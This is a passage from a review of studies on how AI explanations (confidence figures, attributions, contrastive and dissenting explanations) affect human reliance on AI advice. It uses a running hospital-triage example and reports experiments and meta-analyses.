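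### Explanations that argue against the advice

Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, kept the main model's recommendation but added an argument against it from a second model that had made the opposite prediction. They tested this approach with 178 people who judged whether 20 hotel reviews were real or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. The main model was wrong about eight of the reviews.

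One group of participants saw only the main model's answer, and a second also saw the words that supported it. A third group saw those words plus the second model's answer and the words that supported that answer. The fourth group saw words for and against the main model's answer, drawn only from that model.

People who saw the second model's argument followed significantly fewer of the main model's wrong answers than people who saw a single explanation. They also followed fewer than people who saw both sides from one model, so the amount of information can't fully explain the effect. Participants may take a counterargument more seriously when it comes from another model.

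The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. If their accuracy really was the same, then for each additional wrong answer people rejected, they also rejected an additional correct one. The dissenting explanations would then have made them more sceptical but no better at telling when the adviser was wrong. People who saw the second model's argument also reported less trust in the AI. Mishra and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2024 study by Zhuoran Lu and colleagues, in which a disagreeing second opinion reduced reliance whether or not the main adviser was right.

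Buçinca and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from fact-checking. In a 2024 experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues, showing people reasons why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced their reliance on a language model's wrong verdicts.

A dissenting argument is weak evidence if developers can produce one for every case. Reingold and colleagues retrained a neural network on one review at a time until it gave the opposite answer. This worked for roughly 80% of the reviews, and the retrained networks were still about 88% accurate overall. If developers trained a model to give a different answer for patient A, its output would provide an argument for the ward but would not suggest that the original advice was wrong. A different answer from an independent model without such training would be a better warning.

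A dissenting explanation would be more useful when the nurse is about to accept the advice, because she might otherwise never consider the ward. When she is about to depart from the advice, she already has a reason to reject it, and the explanation might only make her more certain. For patient B, it could distract her from the low oxygen. The hotel experiment doesn't test this difference, because participants saw the model's answer before recording their own.

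### Competing diagnoses

A system can also present two competing options and let the decision-maker judge between them. *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, a 2025 workshop paper by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, describes two such designs for medical diagnosis. In one, a single system gives two possible diagnoses and a justification for each. In the other, two systems each argue for a different diagnosis. The doctor always sees at least one alternative and has no single recommendation to depart from.

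Fregosi and colleagues planned to compare these designs with an ordinary adviser in a study of medical students and clinicians in Milan. Each participant would diagnose five cases with a single recommendation and then five with competing diagnoses. The researchers wrote the justifications to be persuasive but fallible, so participants would have to distinguish good arguments from merely convincing ones. The study would measure accuracy, confidence, and whether participants felt that the decisions were their own and that they were responsible for them.

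The researchers published the design while they were still collecting data. Every participant starts with the ordinary adviser, so any improvement in the second half could come partly from practice. The diagnoses are also simulated, which lets the researchers supply a good argument for each side. In triage, a system that had to generate arguments for both intensive care and the ward might have only a weak case for one of them, and two equally polished justifications could make the choice look closer than it was.

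## The three kinds compared, combined and used under time pressure

A triage nurse could receive all three kinds of explanation for every patient, but reading them takes time, and other patients may need urgent care. In November 2020, van der Waa and colleagues gave seven health professionals in the Netherlands an AI adviser that provided all three. Four had done triage as volunteers, for instance with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals.

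### Seven professionals under time pressure

Working alone, each participant assigned care to 16 simulated patients, and then to another 16 with the adviser. There were too few beds, and patients became sicker while they waited for a decision, so time spent reading about one patient could harm another. Explanations appeared in the list of patients, in a patient's file, or when the participant decided against the advice.

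The researchers wrote these explanations by hand in advance, using ratings from the ten non-experts whose choices the adviser followed. The ten had rated how much each fact about a patient influenced them. The feature attribution listed the five facts they had mentioned most often for the recommended type of care. It therefore showed what people believed had influenced them, which may not be what did. If they had favoured married patients without realising it, marital status might not have appeared on the list.

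Participants rarely read any of this. One complained that "all that text took too much time to read" and suggested pictures instead. Afterwards they said that explanations were useful, but their average rating was only 3.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. They were more enthusiastic about the display's estimates of the patient's chance of survival under each type of care. Five participants missed these estimates when the next round left them out.

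The advice itself influenced participants more than the explanations did. They took the adviser's agreement as confirmation, and many took disagreement alone as a sign to change their decision. The adviser had learned from the ten non-experts, but they thought it represented doctors in general. "All those other doctors probably know best," one argued, and another said that this belief allowed him to ignore the explanations. A confidence explanation that began with who the adviser had learned from could have corrected the misunderstanding, but only if participants had read it.

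Van der Waa and colleagues suspect that participants trusted the adviser too much to make time for its explanations. If so, explanations meant to correct excessive trust may not work, because people who trust the adviser too much see no reason to read them.

The researchers report that participants most often wanted an explanation when the adviser disagreed with them. The interviews support this only weakly. Five participants said they had read explanations in the last round, when the system made every decision itself. Two did so only when they disagreed with a decision, and the other three were generally curious.

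Seven interviews can show that professionals may leave explanations unread and suggest why, but not how common this is. They also can't show which of the three kinds works best, or whether any of them improves decisions, because no group worked with the same adviser without explanations. Two participants said that patients arrived too quickly, so professionals might read more of the explanations on a calmer ward.

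### Describing what could happen

In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) had 72 people supervise a firefighting robot in a simulated building. The decisions included whether to put out a fire or evacuate the victims first. The robot predicted how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6, made the less sensitive decisions itself and left the others to the participant. Participants could override this division. Everyone worked with a cautious robot, which handed over any decision above 3.5, and a more independent one, which handed over only those above 5.

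All participants saw the situation, the options and the predicted sensitivity. Some saw nothing else. Others also saw a chart of each fact's Shapley value for the predicted sensitivity. The rest also saw possible good and bad consequences of each option.

The Shapley values had no measurable effect on how often participants overrode the robot. Participants who saw consequences overrode it significantly more often, mainly by taking over decisions. With the more independent robot, the difference was largest for the most sensitive decisions. Even so, participants took over only 27% of the decisions the researchers thought this robot should have left to a human. Neither type of explanation changed participants' trust or the researchers' overall measure of human control.

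Participants who overrode the robot changed who made the decision without first receiving a recommendation, so overriding is not the same as departing from advice. Most participants rescued every victim whatever they saw, so more overriding was not clearly better. The comparison also favoured consequences, because a description of what could go wrong is a more natural reason to step in than the Shapley values' explanation of why a decision counted as sensitive.

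Van der Waa and colleagues proposed a "consequential" type of explanation in 2021, for situations where people see the effects of their control only much later. Whether this is a fourth kind of explanation depends on the adviser. If an adviser recommends the option with the best predicted survival, comparing the survival chances explains why it recommends one option over another, which makes the comparison a contrastive explanation. But the triage adviser adds up points for symptoms, oxygen and marriage and never predicts survival, so a survival estimate would inform the nurse about her patient without explaining how the adviser reached its advice.

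Consequences are therefore better understood as evidence about the options than as a fourth kind of explanation. They could still be more useful to the nurse than the three kinds of explanation. A reliable estimate that patient A would do equally well on the ward would support her plan even if she never discovered the role of marriage. But such estimates are hard to obtain. Staff usually send sicker patients to intensive care, so a simple comparison of past survival rates would make intensive care look worse than it is.

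### Direct comparisons

An attribution may add little if a person already sees the adviser's confidence. Steyvers and Kumar describe an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which people who saw feature attributions made no better decisions than people who saw only the adviser's confidence. The attributions made people more likely to accept advice, whether or not it was right.

Also in 2021, Xinru Wang and Ming Yin compared attributions, counterfactuals and other explanations on two tasks, one more familiar to participants than the other. On the more familiar task, attributions came closest to what the researchers wanted from an explanation, while counterfactuals did not seem to help people calibrate their trust. On the less familiar task, many of the explanations had none of the desired benefits.

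Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested a wider range of explanations with 286 people in eight groups. Participants answered 14 multiple-choice questions about imaginary people, and the adviser was wrong about five of them. One group saw no explanation, and the others each saw a different type, including the probability of every answer, the importance of every fact, and a counterfactual. The counterfactual named the second most likely answer and described how the story would have to change for the adviser to choose it, so it was close to a contrastive explanation with the runner-up as the foil.

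The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, speed or trust, or in how often they followed right or wrong advice. They differed only in how well they thought the adviser explained itself, measured on a scale from 30 to 210.

| Type of explanation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 177 |
| Importance of each fact | 167 |
| Percentage of experts who chose each answer | 166 |
| None | 158 |
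| Probability of each answer | 145 |

Participants rated counterfactuals significantly higher than no explanation, and probabilities significantly lower than every other type. Many of the survey questions asked whether people understood how the adviser reached its answer, which a probability is not meant to show, so the low rating doesn't mean that probabilities are useless. The ratings were also only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.15). With about 36 people per group, the experiment could have missed moderate differences in accuracy.

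Counterfactuals may not be as popular in other settings. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025), people rated explanations in written scenarios, such as a bank's AI system rejecting a loan application. Contrastive explanations were not generally the most popular or the easiest to understand. However, these participants imagined being subject to a decision, and people who have to make one may want different explanations.

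### When an explanation helps

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports three experiments in which the same type of support worked well on one task but not on another. In the first, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the picture missing from a pattern. They answered once alone, again after seeing the adviser's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either text or a heat map of the picture.

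| | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the adviser's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The adviser's answer made participants more accurate but no more confident. The explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate.

The researchers next gave 100 students harder puzzles, with an adviser that was right on about six in ten of them. Students without an adviser solved 24.6%, and those with one solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on the type of support. Adding written explanations, heat maps or probabilities to the adviser's answer made no significant difference.

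Results were very different when 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The adviser was again right about six out of ten questions.

| Support | Accuracy | Followed correct advice | Replaced wrong advice with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Advice with probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Advice with an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
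| Advice with a language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Only the students who read the language model's explanations did better than the adviser's 60%. One likely reason is that people can check a written argument against a written question step by step, but find it hard to match a verbal description of a visual pattern to the picture. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they let people verify the advice. But the researchers changed the task, the model and the explanations together, so they can't say which of the three mattered.

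The successful explanations were ordinary written reasoning. They didn't list the weight of each fact or respond to the student's own choice, so the result doesn't favour any of the three kinds. The probabilities probably failed because the model, ChatGPT-5, often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so they did little to help students spot its mistakes.

On the visual puzzles, students did not fully use the information in the probabilities. The researchers tried a simple rule on the answers of the students who had seen them. The rule accepted the adviser's answer if its probability was far enough ahead of the runner-up's, and otherwise kept the student's answer. It would have reached 69.5% accuracy, compared with the students' 60.5%. This calculation reused existing answers, so the rule might do less well with new participants.

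### Averages over many experiments

Three meta-analyses, each combining the results of many experiments, put these results in context. All three use Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two group averages in standard deviations.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed more than 100 studies, mostly of older types of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read 420 papers. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covered 33 studies in which people chose between fixed options with the help of explanations.

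| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 |
| | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.53 |
| | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.35 |
| Haag, 2026 | Advice with explanations, compared with no advice | 0.52 |
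| | Advice with explanations, compared with advice alone | 0.09 |

Haag's last figure, 0.09, is the most relevant because it measures only what an explanation adds to advice. An effect of that size would move an average person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile of people who received advice alone. Even this may be too high, because the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk.

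Haag also compared attributions, counterfactuals and explanations by example, and found that the type made no significant difference. The theory of cognitive fit, which holds that information helps when its form suits the task, may explain this. If so, no type would be best for every task, and an average could hide large benefits on particular tasks, such as the one on the logic questions. Such exceptions seem uncommon, however, since the results varied little after Haag removed five unusual ones.

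In the 2026 analysis of generative AI, people gained more from working with AI instead of alone in experiments where the AI gave explanations. This is weaker evidence than Haag's because those experiments also differed from the others in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so the explanations may have had little to do with the larger gains.

### What each kind adds

The average results do not rule out combining the three kinds, since each answers a different question. For the patients the nurse wants to send to the ward, her software could show all three as follows:

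| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in intensive care | 66% | 59% |
| Attribution, compared with the average patient | Severe symptoms +1.20, normal oxygen −0.30, married +0.50 | Severe symptoms +1.20, low oxygen +0.70, unmarried −0.50 |
| Contrast with the ward | Intensive care leads by 0.8, but the ward would lead by 0.2 if the patient were unmarried | Intensive care leads by 0.4, but the ward would lead by 0.2 if oxygen were normal |

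Of the three explanations, only the confidence figure shows how likely the advice is to be right, but it doesn't show that marital status matters. The attribution shows that the adviser uses marital status, but lists it for both patients even though marital status decided the advice only for patient A. The contrast shows which fact decided the advice in each case.

Reading explanations only for low-confidence advice would be risky, because with a cut-off of 60% the nurse would miss the bias in patient A's advice.

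In a loan task, Cau and Spano (2025) combined the AI system's prediction, confidence and accuracy with explanations based on examples, features, rules or counterfactuals. CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), their research group's summary, concludes that combining styles of explanation may work better than using one. It also warns that confidence figures can guide people's reliance but need careful calibration. A combination that helps someone with plenty of time may be too much for a triage nurse, and Steyvers and Kumar note that too much information can make decisions worse.

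### Choosing what to show and when

Suppose the nurse needs two seconds to read a confidence figure and 20 seconds to read each of the other two explanations. Reading all three for 16 patients would take her about 11 minutes. If she instead read the confidence figure for everyone and a contrastive explanation only for the five patients where she was about to depart from the advice, she would need just over two minutes.

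This suggests a sequence in which the software always shows confidence, shows the attribution on request, and shows the contrast when the nurse is about to depart from the advice. The sequence is an inference from separate findings, and none of these experiments compared it with another arrangement. The evidence is also stronger for some parts of the sequence than for others.

Showing confidence every time is easy, and people respond to it. But Zhang and colleagues found that it did not make final decisions more accurate, and the LSAT experiment shows that it can be nearly useless if the adviser is often sure of its wrong answers. A hospital would have to check that the adviser's confidence is higher when its advice is right before showing it permanently on the screen.

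Leaving attributions out of the standard display would probably do little harm, because the average benefit of explanations is small. It might even help, since attributions made people's loan decisions less fair in Goyal and colleagues' experiment. However, if attributions are available only on request, nurses on a busy ward might almost never open them. In Kornowicz's income experiment, more than a third of the people who had to click to see the evidence did not always do so. Someone who reviews the adviser's recommendations later, without patients waiting, may be better able to use attributions than the nurse.

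The main reason to show a contrast when the adviser disagrees with someone is that people pay more attention then, spending longer on the decision. But they are also under the most pressure to give in. Several participants in van der Waa and colleagues' study took disagreement alone as a reason to change their minds, and contrasts with people's own choices did not reduce overreliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. The display should therefore state the deciding fact plainly, as in "the ward would lead if the patient were unmarried".

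The sequence can also miss bias when the nurse agrees with the advice. If she had the ward in mind for patient D, who is unmarried, she would see only a confidence of 51%, with no contrast. The software could catch this by rerunning the adviser for every patient with marital status reversed and displaying a warning only when the advice changed. This would add no reading time for the other patients, but it would still miss bias that acts through proxies for marital status.

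### Order and time

Software can show the advice immediately, after the person's own decision, on request or after a delay. Steyvers and Kumar report mixed results for these arrangements. Some research suggests that people who decide before seeing the advice are more accurate than people who get no help, while other studies found no difference in overall performance. One comparison found that giving advice on request did not improve overall accuracy. A delay can help, possibly because people use it to think about the problem themselves.

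The software can show a contrast when the nurse departs from the advice without requiring her to decide before seeing it. It could show the advice at once and add the contrast only if she selected the ward, before she confirmed her choice. This would save her from making every decision twice, but the advice would already have influenced her choice. Asking for her decision first would make her initial judgment more independent but take extra time for every patient.

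Steyvers and Kumar also describe an experiment in which people were more likely to detect an AI system's errors when they had more time. They suggest that people under pressure ignore AI output when they don't expect it to be worth the time and effort. A nurse may be sensible to skip an explanation if she expects it to repeat what she already knows. Van der Waa and colleagues propose that advisers adjust their explanations to the user's workload, for example by detecting when someone is too busy to read. That would prevent overload, but a nurse with little time to think for herself would also get less help in checking the advice.
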